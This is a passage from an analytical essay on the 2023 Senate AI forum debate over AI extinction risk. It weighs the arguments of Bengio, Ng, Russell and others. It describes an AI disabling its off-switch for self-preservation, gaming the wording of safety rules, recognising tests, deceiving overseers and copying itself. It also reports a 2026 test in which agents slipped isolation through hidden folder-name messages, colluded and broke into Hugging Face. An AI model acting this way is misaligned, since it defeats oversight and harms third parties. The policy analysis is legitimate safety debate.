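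A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio made the comparison more exact. He imagines a system with a main goal, G, and an approximate safety rule, S, written in ordinary language. If the system can easily achieve G without violating any interpretation of S, everything works well. If it can't do so easily, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find an interpretation of S that keeps to the wording but defeats the purpose. On this account, a system could pass every easy test and still fail on a hard task, where people would most want its help.

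Bourgon focused more on why nobody would notice an AI's goal going wrong than on how it would go wrong. He wrote that developers "grow" an AI more than they build it. They design a learning procedure that produces trillions of numbers, which somehow yield the system's behaviour. Developers cannot identify which of these numbers hold the model's goals. Researchers can read more of a model's internal activity than they could in 2023, but not enough to list all its goals.

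### Why it might resist, and why not unplug it

An AI system can have a reason to avoid being turned off even if it has no instinct for survival. Suppose its only goal is to finish a project, and it will certainly succeed unless its operators turn it off first, which there is a 10% chance they will do. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it leaves the off switch alone, and a 100% chance if it can disable the switch without any risk. The same is true whether the project is curing a disease or sorting mail. This is why writers on AI safety call self-preservation an "instrumental" goal, meaning one that is useful for achieving almost any other.

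If an attempt to disable the switch has more than a 10% chance of failing, and the operators would respond to a failed attempt by turning the system off, the system does better by leaving the switch alone. A weak system would then behave the same way as a well-meaning one, so good behaviour today would be poor evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

The calculation assumes that the system has no goal except the project. If it also gave enough weight to obeying an order to stop, it would have no reason to interfere with the switch. The third step of the argument therefore depends on the second, as Bengio accepted. He wrote that developers could reduce the danger by prioritizing human safety over the system's self-preservation, but that the technology to do this effectively did not yet exist.

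Senators still hear much the same argument. Hinton addressed a Senate briefing on AI in September 2026. Ten days later, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", with no bad actor involved.

Bengio gave several reasons why unplugging a dangerous machine might not work. In his forum statement he pointed out that whoever controls the machine may not want to unplug it. An unscrupulous developer might have ordered the dangerous behaviour, and an honest one might be making too much money from the system to stop. He thought giving a regulator an off-switch would help in both cases. His *FAQ* adds that a system could become dangerous too quickly for people to react or too subtly for them to notice, and that software is easy to copy, so turning off one machine may not be enough. Shutting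 down a system also would not recall a computer virus or biological weapon it had already released.

Copying is the weakest of these replies for the largest models, because they run on expensive, specialised chips. Bourgon himself wanted governments to control those chips because they are hard to obtain, and a system that needs them can run in fewer places. But running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and a system good at hacking could use other people's machines.

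A system would also not need a body to act in the world. Russell observed that AI could already send email, hire people and buy goods and services online, including DNA synthesis. At the July hearing, Bengio asked whether it would be impossible for a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account to copy itself, commit fraud, recruit criminals or design a weapon. It is hard to be confident that it would be. But that falls well short of showing that such actions are likely, and Bengio assumed that the AI would be superhuman.

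In 2023, the best protection was that the systems were not capable enough. Bourgon wrote that they posed no existential threat, but that there was a significant chance near-future systems would, as they learned to carry out complex, multi-step tasks without human involvement. That fairly describes what AI agents do in late 2026, so by Bourgon's test, people can no longer count on AI's limited abilities to protect them for long.

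### Losing control without a struggle

Bengio also described how people could lose control of AI even if it has no harmful goal and does not resist them. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than people, companies and governments will let it make more decisions to keep up with rivals doing the same. They will also check those decisions less, because checking takes time and money. Each organisation may have a sensible reason for each step, and people could lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. The off-switch would still work, but people might depend on the system too much to use it.

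This version is easier to accept because it relies less on assumptions about machines and more on ordinary competition. It is also less clear that it would lead to extinction, because a slow change gives people time to notice problems and respond, as stock exchanges did when they introduced automatic trading halts after sudden crashes.

Bengio would worry about even a perfectly obedient AI, because it would give enormous power to whoever it obeyed. He warned the senators that people could use such a system to gain economic, political or military dominance, and that democracy depends on preventing such concentrations of power. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) treats this as a separate category of catastrophe from loss of control and the chaos that weak actors could cause.

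The two dangers call for opposite policies. If only one organisation is allowed to build the most powerful AI, that organisation is easier to watch, but there is nobody to restrain it. If many are allowed to build it, power is spread more widely, but any one of them could make a fatal mistake. At the forum, Bengio proposed a compromise in which a small group of publicly funded laboratories in several democracies would build it and could defend everyone else if one of their systems went wrong.

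### From "not understood" to "lost"

Bourgon, Bengio and Russell drew conclusions of very different strength. Bourgon wrote that a loss of control "will result" if people build smarter-than-human AI with anything like their current understanding, and that the most likely outcome of building it before solving alignment is human extinction. Bengio called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", but conceded that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that nobody has reproduced and studied in a laboratory. Russell called the risk of continuing towards AGI with current levels of safety and understanding "unacceptable". That is partly a judgement about how much risk people should accept, so someone could agree with it while putting the odds at one in a thousand.

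Bourgon's conclusion needs the most evidence. People often control things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see its effects on patients. Not knowing a system's goals is a good reason to doubt that they are safe, but it is not evidence that they are deadly.

The best answer to the aspirin example is that aspirin does not behave differently when someone is testing it, and a bad batch does not kill everyone. Bengio told the July hearing that people usually fix loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI they might get only a few chances. If that is right, the trial and error that made other technologies safe will not work for superhuman AI. This supports Bengio's "distinct possibility" and Russell's "unacceptable" quite well. To support "most likely", Bourgon also has to show that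 the system's goals will usually be bad enough to kill people and that nobody will manage to stop it.

Bourgon offered two arguments that bear on this. The first was that many species died out after humans arrived, which was also the starting point for the more worried participants in the 2023 forecasting project. He added that humans were not hostile to those species but had conflicting goals. The comparison makes it plausible that a more capable AI could kill people by accident. But no other species designed humans, chose what they learned or tested them before release, as developers can with AI.

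Bourgon also argued that AI progress will not stop at human level. He wrote that when scientists automate a task such as chess, AI "quickly and permanently" overtakes people, and he expected the same for scientific research, manipulating people and gaining power. Russell's July testimony includes a counterexample. His research group found that an average human player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by using an unusual but legal style of play. An AI trying to take over might have similar blind spots, but so might an AI that had learned to behave safely, which is the lesson Russell drew about trustworthy systems.

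Bengio's *FAQ* includes a way to find out which step a sceptic rejects. It asks for four probabilities, on the assumption that society and its laws do not change in any relevant way:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- **C:** if A happens, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
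- **D:** if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is roughly A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D). The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. Someone who answers 50% for A, 30% for B and 40% for C gets 58% for the brackets. Their estimate of the risk is then 23% if they trust existing defences to work 20% of the time, 5.8% at 80%, and about 0.3% at 99%. Two people who give the same answers for A, B and C can therefore differ eightyfold on the risk because they disagree about society's defences. Statements B and C refer to "someone on Earth", so both become more likely as more people gain access, which is why Bengio thought that restricting access would help so much.

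Other AI systems might be part of the defence. Bengio agreed they could help, but thought people would first need to know how to make those systems safe. He most feared a sudden advance that put one system far ahead of the others, leaving the defenders outmatched. This defence looks more promising if several developers advance at about the same speed, as they have so far.

Bengio has since become more hopeful about solving the technical problem, though recent events have alarmed him. He told Fortune (2026) in January that in 2023 he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but that he now thought a solution might exist. In September, after AI systems had broken into real computer networks during tests, Bengio's *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026) described recent cybersecurity incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control. A week later he told the news agency AFP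 that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed safeguards like those for nuclear weapons, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

Bengio favours AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own and takes no action in the world. In his 2023 *FAQ*, he was already confident that people could build such a system and that it would be useful and safe. But he also pointed out that it would be easy to write a program that asked it questions and acted on the answers, which would turn it into an agent.

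## The view that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated

Bengio's four probabilities can give a large risk or a tiny one, depending on the values people assign them. Ng gave the senators a similar calculation with three probabilities of his own and estimated a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction per century. Ng, Casado and Omaar were the clearest sceptics among the guests who filed statements. Ng thought extinction implausible, Casado complained that the people warning about it had no data, and Omaar mainly disliked the quasi-religious language. Omaar took the danger more seriously than the other two.

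### The case against alarm

Ng helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera. In his newsletter, The Batch (2023), he wrote that in the months before the forum he had sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how AI could cause it. They described a bad actor using AI to make a biological weapon, or an AI system driving humans to extinction by accident. He told the senators that he still saw no "plausible path" to extinction. He wrote that most of the arguments amounted to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove, and compared this to being unable to prove that radio waves from Earth would not lead aliens to find humanity and wipe it out.

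Many experts find extinction plausible, and Ng gave two reasons they might be wrong. For the first, he quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people asked about the chance of a tsunami hitting California picture one and then tend to overestimate the chance. Ng thought the same happens with AI. If the true chance of a catastrophe were one in a million, someone asked to estimate it would probably name a higher figure. Averaging experts' opinions does not remove an error that most of them share. Ng's second reason was that many people gain from fear.

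Ng also thought that fear was itself harmful. Some students were avoiding AI because they did not want to contribute to human extinction. Congress had limited time for AI, and worry about extinction could distract it from products that were already risky. AI might also help people deal with pandemics and climate change, so Ng wanted anyone estimating AI's risks to count the risks it reduces as well.

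Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, put "AI Doomerism" first among the greatest technological risks of the AI era. He wrote that people were predicting the end of humanity with "minimal or no data". He argued that panic could lead to bad rules that held back useful applications, and could draw money and attention away from existing threats such as cyberattacks. His argument concerns the burden of proof and does not estimate the risk, so someone could accept his point about evidence and still be unsure how large the risk is.

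Casado's standard is reasonable for most laws but hard to apply to extinction, since direct data would come too late to use. Data on the steps towards extinction can come earlier. Casado did not meet the standard himself when he claimed, without giving data, that recent advances had solved the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions.

Ng's appeal to psychology is also largely inconclusive. People overrate dangers they can picture, but they also neglect dangers they have never lived through, as many governments did with pandemics before 2020. Ng tried to supply what is needed to tell which mistake the experts are making, an estimate that does not rest on their intuitions.

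### One extinction in a billion years

Ng proposed that anyone who fears a catastrophe should make a Fermi estimate by listing the steps leading to it, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities. Ng's example was an AI that is asked to reduce carbon emissions and decides the best way is to wipe out humans.

| Step | Ng's estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 | Advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm |
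| Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it | Less than 1 in 100 | Companies, universities and others are getting better at identifying AI risks |
| The rogue system gains the ability to kill every human | Less than 1 in 100 | It would probably have to make Earth uninhabitable, and safeguards protect the tools that could do so, such as nuclear weapons |

Multiplying 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 gives a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction over a hundred years. If the risk stays the same in every century, the average wait for an extinction is ten million centuries, or a billion years. Ng offered the billion-year figure to readers who might find any chance above zero scary.

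He called the calculation hypothetical, meant to illustrate the method "rather than give a definitive answer". He admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable, such as the assumption that an AI that wiped out humanity would be one of the top systems. He thought more rigorous study would give a better number. But he wrote that "regardless" he believed the risk of this scenario was vanishingly small, so his caveats apply to his figure of one in ten million but not to his conclusion.

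A week after the forum, in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), Ng described an experiment that bears on the first step. He gave GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war, told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and pointed out that humans were the biggest cause. He tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

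This is evidence against the crudest form of Russell's Midas problem, but it is not enough to support a figure as low as 1 in 1,000. If something fails to happen in *n* independent trials, its highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*, by a common rule of thumb. Ng would therefore have needed around 3,000 attempts without a launch to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Even then, the result would hold only for GPT-4 and for that kind of test, and a model is probably most likely to refuse when the button is marked for nuclear war.

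### Problems with the calculation

Multiplying the probabilities is the right method, but each one has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Ng's wording allows for this, since other systems can only miss a rogue AI if there is one, but his reasons do not take it into account. He refers only in general terms to the growing ability to identify risks and the safeguards around weapons. An AI that has reached the second step has a lethal goal that its developers failed to catch, so it may also be unusually capable or good at hiding.

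To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose there is a 1% chance that one AI system gets far ahead of all the others and a 99% chance that several advance together.

| | One system far ahead | Several advance together | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top system goes rogue | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Other systems fail to stop it | 50% | 0.5% | About 1% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | 20% | 0.8% | About 1% |

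The averages match Ng's three estimates, and multiplying them gives his 1 in 10 million. But all the danger in this example comes from the case where one system is far ahead, and the risk from that case is 1% × 10% × 50% × 20%, or 1 in 10,000. The true risk is therefore a thousand times the product of the averages.

Multiplying general estimates could also overstate the risk, because an AI that misunderstood people so badly that it tried to cut their emissions by killing them might be too incompetent to succeed. The risk depends on what sort of system gets past the first step, which Ng did not discuss.

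He also estimated only one route to extinction. His figure leaves out people who deliberately set an AI to kill, the gradual handover of decisions that Bengio described, and disasters that some people survive but from which civilisation never recovers. Ng listed cyberattacks and biological weapons as separate catastrophes that deserved their own estimates, though he thought a biological weapon would be hard to make even with AI's help. A hundred routes as unlikely as his would still total only about 1 in 100,000, but the omission matters if one of the missing routes is far more likely than the one he chose.

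Another weakness of the billion-year figure is that it assumes a constant risk. That is an odd assumption for AI, because new technologies are often most dangerous while people are still learning to handle them. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 in the century when people first build very capable AI, and zero after that. Averaged over a million years, the risk is 1 in 10 million per century, which is Ng's figure, but people living in the first century face a risk 10,000 times higher.

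Nobody has good data for any of the three steps, so the estimate for each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Goes rogue | Others fail to stop it | Gains the ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's estimates | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Each ten times higher | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each a hundred times higher | 1 in 10 | Certain | Certain | 1 in 10 |

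In a world of eight billion people, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 deaths on average, while a 1 in 10,000 chance amounts to 800,000. The last row is close to what some worried researchers believe, which is that a top system could well go rogue and nothing would then stop it. Sceptics usually give higher odds than Ng. Their median in the 2023 forecasting project was 0.12%, which is 12,000 times his figure, though it covered more than extinction.

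Very small estimates have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out formally. An argument that a catastrophe is unlikely gives its probability only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The assumed 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is modest. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

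Ng's argument is much rougher than a scientific paper, as he acknowledged. If it has a 10% chance of being seriously wrong, and the chance of extinction is 1% in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, and his estimate of 1 in 10 million contributes almost nothing to it.

Someone could misuse this formula to inflate any fear, including Ng's alien invasion. It gives a large result only when the catastrophe would be reasonably likely if the reassuring argument were wrong, and people disagree about whether that is true of AI. So the formula does not prove that the risk is 1 in 1,000, but it means Ng's calculation cannot show that the risk is far lower.

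Ng's demand for explicit scenarios with stated probabilities holds up much better than his numbers. He wanted Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write realistic scenarios and estimate the odds of each. Listing the steps lets two people find the one they disagree about, which was also the purpose of Bengio's four questions. Some worried researchers now make the kind of forecast Ng asked for. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed the researcher, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Christiano described a concrete scenario and saw a one in three chance that, unless development slows, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do, which is only part of the way to extinction, but it has a deadline, so events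 can count against it.

### The collider comparison

Omaar began with the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in a widely read article in the *Financial Times*. She wrote that critics had long accused scientists of playing God, for example over genetic engineering and artificial insemination, and that the accusation conveys a story more than facts. The accelerator in her black-hole comparison was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which had been nicknamed the "God machine". Two physicists had written that such machines would be "black hole factories" if space had extra dimensions. The collider started up in 2008 and no dangerous black hole appeared. Omaar thought it would have been misguided to halt physics research because of what a researcher might someday cause.

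The story shows that a fear can be wrong even when respectable scientists share it. However, any list of past fears of extinction will contain only false ones, because nobody would survive to record a true one. It is better to judge such a fear by what people knew before they switched the machine on.

Physicists knew a great deal about the possible danger from the Large Hadron Collider before it began operating. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) examined that danger for CERN. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the forces between particles were too weak for the collider to make a black hole. If extra dimensions made one possible, physicists expected it to evaporate before it reached the walls of the detector.

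The review also gave reassuring evidence that did not depend on that theory. It came from cosmic rays, which are particles from space. More than 3 × 10²² of them with at least the energy of an LHC collision had struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to running the collider's whole planned programme about a hundred thousand times. The Sun, which is much larger, had been through the equivalent of about a billion programmes.

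This evidence was incomplete because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes could form and grow dangerously, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see the stars.

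No argument for the safety of AI is as strong as the one for the collider. No accepted theory predicts what goals a system will acquire in training. Years of widespread AI use without a catastrophe are less reassuring than the evidence from cosmic rays, because cosmic rays were more powerful than the collider, whereas the AI systems used so far are less capable than the ones people fear. Humanity has also survived states and large companies, which can do things no individual can and often have aims of their own, but this too is limited reassurance because they are made of people, who need food and air and sometimes refuse orders.

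The International AI Safety Report may be the nearest thing to CERN's review. Its 2026 edition found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The finding depends on what AI cannot yet do, such as plan autonomously over long periods or resist attempts to shut it down, so it will no longer be reassuring if AI gets good enough at those things.

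Even in physics, a calculation can justify only so much confidence. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the review's authors, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 work on how courts should treat such dangers, argues that the total risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces this problem, and the physicists had one in their evidence from the stars. They put a limit on the danger without proving beyond all doubt that the collider was harmless. That is also the best reply to Ng's complaint about proving a negative, because a worried senator needs only a credible limit.

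The lack of such a limit for AI does not make the risk high, but it means sceptics cannot be as confident as the physicists were. Omaar did not claim quite as much confidence, writing that the absence of a disaster at CERN was no reason to ignore potential risks. Some experts were warning about AGI while others dismissed the danger, and she accepted that policymakers were "unable to know which group is right about the future".

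Her proposed institute was modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which looks for signs of life elsewhere without assuming it exists. The institute would watch for AGI, take reports from companies and whistleblowers, and plan who to notify and what to do. She thought a body like the UN's climate panel might find only a "brittle consensus", since research on AI safety was still young. If Bengio is right about how quickly AGI might act, an alarm raised once it exists could come too late, so a lot would depend on the plan. Still, her position is more cautious than the comparison with the collider suggests.

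### Who gains from fear

Ng told the senators that some people who spread fear of AI were sincere, but that there were many incentives to exaggerate. He said large companies could use fear to win rules that kept out new competitors, charities could raise money to fight "the phantoms they conjured", and individuals could gain publicity and speaking fees.

Ng went further in October 2024, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He wrote that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed danger to attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. He had also seen people start with mild warnings, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. Some then continued because they wanted to stay consistent with their earlier statements. This is the most useful part of his argument because it explains how a sincere person could come to exaggerate.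 It also applies to sceptics, because people who have called these fears science fiction for years have the same reason not to back down. Ng cautioned that a specific person's motives are hard to guess, and wrote that he preferred to argue about policies on their merits.

The accusation returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about extinction. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed in a post that put the risk at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took the post for a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The article pointed out that influential figures in AI had held similar views for years.

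Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and said that AI leaders who spread such stories "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning. He was leaving the company, and *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Constantin's outlet looked into the posts that followed and found people imitating one another, but no coordinated campaign. Hubinger's case is less clear, because a coming share offering is a reason to make the product sound powerful but also a reason not to frighten investors and regulators. Huang has an obvious financial interest too, since a slowdown in AI would hurt demand for Nvidia's chips, so anyone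 who dismisses Hubinger's 10% estimate because of money should also dismiss Huang's estimate of zero.

### The sceptics' later views

Ng's view has hardly changed. In March 2026, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respected the honesty of people who sincerely worried about extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He was more concerned about organisations that surveyed the public to find messages that would turn people against AI. According to Constantin, he told Bloomberg TV in September that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation.

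Ng's newsletter, The Batch, has covered events that bear on his own calculation. *Halloween 2026* (2026) opens with a letter in which he calls fear-mongering an old tactic but thinks the latest concerns are worth examining from time to time. The issue also describes a July 2026 OpenAI test in which AI agents had to exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they found they could leave one another messages in folder names on an internal service. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned work to one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. About 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and built programs that restarted themselves after being deleted.

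In his second step, Ng gave other leading AI systems at least a 99% chance of exposing or stopping a rogue one. In this incident, large numbers of agents instead helped one another get around restrictions. The incident doesn't directly test his assumption, because the agents all came from one developer and were pursuing their assigned tasks, with no sign that they wanted to hurt anyone. But it shows that AI systems will not necessarily police one another, so 99% looks far too confident unless developers build separate systems for that purpose and show that they work. The break-in also weakens the reason he gave for his first estimate, because a model may know that people want it to obey the law and still break into a company's computers.

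Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, restated his position a year after the forum. He wanted new rules only for "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems, and only once researchers understood it. He said many people had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much more powerful models had since had "minimal effects on the threat landscape". He said others had expected deepfakes to skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen a single meaningful example.

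Neither example was a warning about extinction, and both concerned much weaker systems than those of late 2026. At the forum, Casado distinguished speculative fears from real threats such as cyberattacks. The Hugging Face break-in had elements of both, since it was a cyberattack by agents acting beyond their developer's intentions. It is not clear whether the events of 2026 have changed his mind.

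Omaar seems not to have returned to the question herself, but the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with her think tank, published Daniel Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* in 2026. Castro repeats the collider comparison and links to Omaar's statement. He argues that there is "no empirical basis" for Hubinger's 10% or any other probability of extinction, because there is no historical record to calculate it from. This objection applies equally to Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million.

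Castro also stresses that extinction would require a long chain of events. AI must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources. People must then fail to detect or contain it, and it must overcome any remaining obstacles. How likely this chain is depends on the probability of each of its five steps. If each step has a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole chain has a 59% chance. At 50% each, the chance falls to 3%, and at 10% each, to 1 in 100,000. Castro accepts that researchers have demonstrated parts of the chain in controlled settings, and wants governments and companies to test dangerous capabilities and improve containment while the uncertainty remains. Omaar told the senators something similar in 2023.

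## The view that harms already happening come first

Ng had warned the senators that fear of extinction could use up the limited time Congress had for AI. Haven shared that worry and proposed a programme of legislation in response. She wrote that dealing with AI's theoretical future risks "begins with addressing the ways AI is harming Americans now". Cummings and Bell also started from present harms, though neither dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. Balasubramaniyan and Playter wrote mostly about dangers that their own companies deal with, and fit this position only in part. Ballantyne, who might have made the case for workers, has no posted statement.

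### Harms with known victims

Haven listed racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, civil rights abuses in policing, damage to jobs, and heavy use of water and energy. She cited research or press reports for each.

Twelve days after the forum, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, read out a *Guardian* report of one such case on their podcast (Bender and Hanna, 2023, *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*). A man named Carlos had fled Brazil after a gang murdered his son. Staff at a Californian immigration detention centre relied on an AI translation tool that could not process his regional accent, and he spent six months there unable to communicate properly with anyone.

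Cummings called the lasting effect of such treatment "data trauma". Old records contain past discrimination, and a system that learns from them can pass it on to a new generation by denying people services or singling them out for surveillance. She wanted "trauma-informed" audits that would involve the affected communities and consider mental and physical effects. She did not explain how to measure trauma or who would do the auditing, so her proposal would be harder to turn into law than Haven's. Cummings also asked how to prepare for doomsday scenarios.

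Bell's group, Fidutam, which said it had more than 1,500 members, was concerned about the workers who keep AI running. Its *AI Insight Forum Statement* described "digital sweatshops", where people moderate content and organise data for little or no pay. Fidutam wanted more transparent systems, privacy protections and separate risk criteria for different types of AI. It also considered AGI a possible doomsday scenario that was becoming more plausible as chips improved. It consulted the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, about long-term safeguards.

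*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that scams, blackmail and non-consensual imagery are already occurring, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. A single case is enough to prove that a harm exists, but Congress would need better data to decide which harms to tackle first.

### Fake voices and armed robots

Pindrop sells technology that verifies callers' identities. Its chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2023), wrote in *Statement of Vijay A. Balasubramaniyan* that deepfakes could be the most harmful of generative AI's potential risks because they could "break all online trust". Three seconds of someone's speech were enough to fake their voice. Criminals were using such fakes to pose as relatives in trouble, and families lost an average of $11,000. He did not discuss AGI or extinction.

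His main remedy was "liveness detection", software that looks for traces a machine leaves in audio or video, such as unnaturally even pauses or poor lip sync. He reported that Pindrop's version was more than 99% accurate, and 90% accurate on fakes from programs new to it. Even 99% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use fake voices, and the software classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It catches 99 fakes but also flags 999 genuine callers, so only about one flagged call in eleven is a fake.

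Balasubramaniyan recommended combining liveness detection with other checks, including voice biometrics, which test whether a speaker is the right person and not just a real one. He also wanted social media platforms to label AI-generated content, and he supported watermarks, though he thought criminals could avoid them by using open-source tools. His other three requests were federal standards for certifying deepfake detectors, a government pilot programme for liveness detection, and incentives for companies to offer voice checks. The scams were real, but all three requests could bring Pindrop business, so Congress had reason to seek independent advice on the remedy.

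Playter was closer to Ng than to Haven on AGI. In *Written Statement of Robert Playter*, Playter (2023) called a robot doomsday "implausible" and said he knew of no AGI on the immediate horizon. His company's Atlas robot could do a backflip, but he thought it might be decades before it could tie shoelaces, so people should not infer general intelligence from one impressive skill. Robots also have to be manufactured, which limits how quickly they can spread. This is some reassurance about robots, but not about the software that worried Russell. In November 2025 he told Euronews (2025) that robots might be in homes in five to ten years.

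He asked Congress to ban weapons on general-purpose robots in civilian life, with exceptions for the armed forces and bomb squads. He also wanted federal guidance on police use, training for workers whose jobs robots would disrupt, and a national robotics strategy to compete with China.

Playter gave two examples of how hard it can be to write good rules even for present machines. A privacy law might require developers to blur faces in training images, but robots might then be worse at noticing people and moving safely around them. An emergency stop button could also create risks, because a robot that loses power on a staircase could fall on someone. If anyone can press the button, a criminal could disable a police robot. Bengio's off-switch for regulators could be just as difficult to design, even if the machine did not resist.

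### Whether rules for present harms would help with later ones

Haven saw catastrophe as one risk on a spectrum, and thought it did not need an entirely different kind of regulation. To enforce laws against present harms, the government would need people who can test AI systems, access to information about how companies train them, and the power to stop their use. It could then use the same staff and powers to look for new dangers. Haven pointed out that researchers had learned by testing AI that it could help make poisons.

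This plan would be worth the effort even if AGI never came, which is a big advantage over preparing only for AGI. It would also let inspectors practice on frequent cases where they could find out whether they had been right.

Bourgon wrote that one of his central points in the discussion was that coming general AI systems are different, so "we can't just use the same playbook" as in the last fifty years. Bengio agreed that society often does well by dealing with a technology's risks as they appear, but thought AI was an exception. Applying three of Haven's safeguards to a biased benefits system and to the kind of system Bengio feared makes the difficulty clearer.

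| Safeguard | Biased benefits system | System that resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Auditors can compare its decisions about different groups | It may recognise the test and behave well until release |
| A human in the loop | An official can overrule a bad decision | It may deceive or persuade the official |
| The option not to use AI | The agency can return to human caseworkers | It may already have copied itself elsewhere |

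Testing before release can also come too late, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Haven had said that a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure belonged to the "realm of thought experiments". The break-in makes that description hard to defend, even though Hugging Face is not a power grid.

Still, a government that cannot audit a benefits system is unlikely to be able to audit an AI system that is trying to deceive it. Haven's institutions seem necessary for addressing the larger danger, though perhaps not sufficient, and neither Russell nor Bengio argued against building them. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) said he did not mean to imply that existing harms should be neglected, only that the problem of control needed adequate attention. He wanted developers to prove that their systems would not do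 certain unacceptable things, including both defaming real people and replicating themselves.

In his *FAQ*, Bengio asked whether people should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. The comparison is imperfect because cutting emissions helps with both droughts and rising seas, while making a hiring tool fairer does nothing to stop another system from escaping human control. Bengio's better argument, in the same answer, was that both kinds of harm call for audits, oversight and tests. In an article for TIME, volunteers who had helped draft the 2023 extinction statement and gather its signatures also rejected the "false dichotomy".

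Fidutam likewise told Congress to reject a "false choice" between near-term and long-term risks. But it complained that wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, were drawing support away from groups that work on algorithmic injustice. Both points can be true, because one law can cover both discrimination and loss of control, while money donated to one cause is not available for the other.

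### Whether small harms grow into large ones

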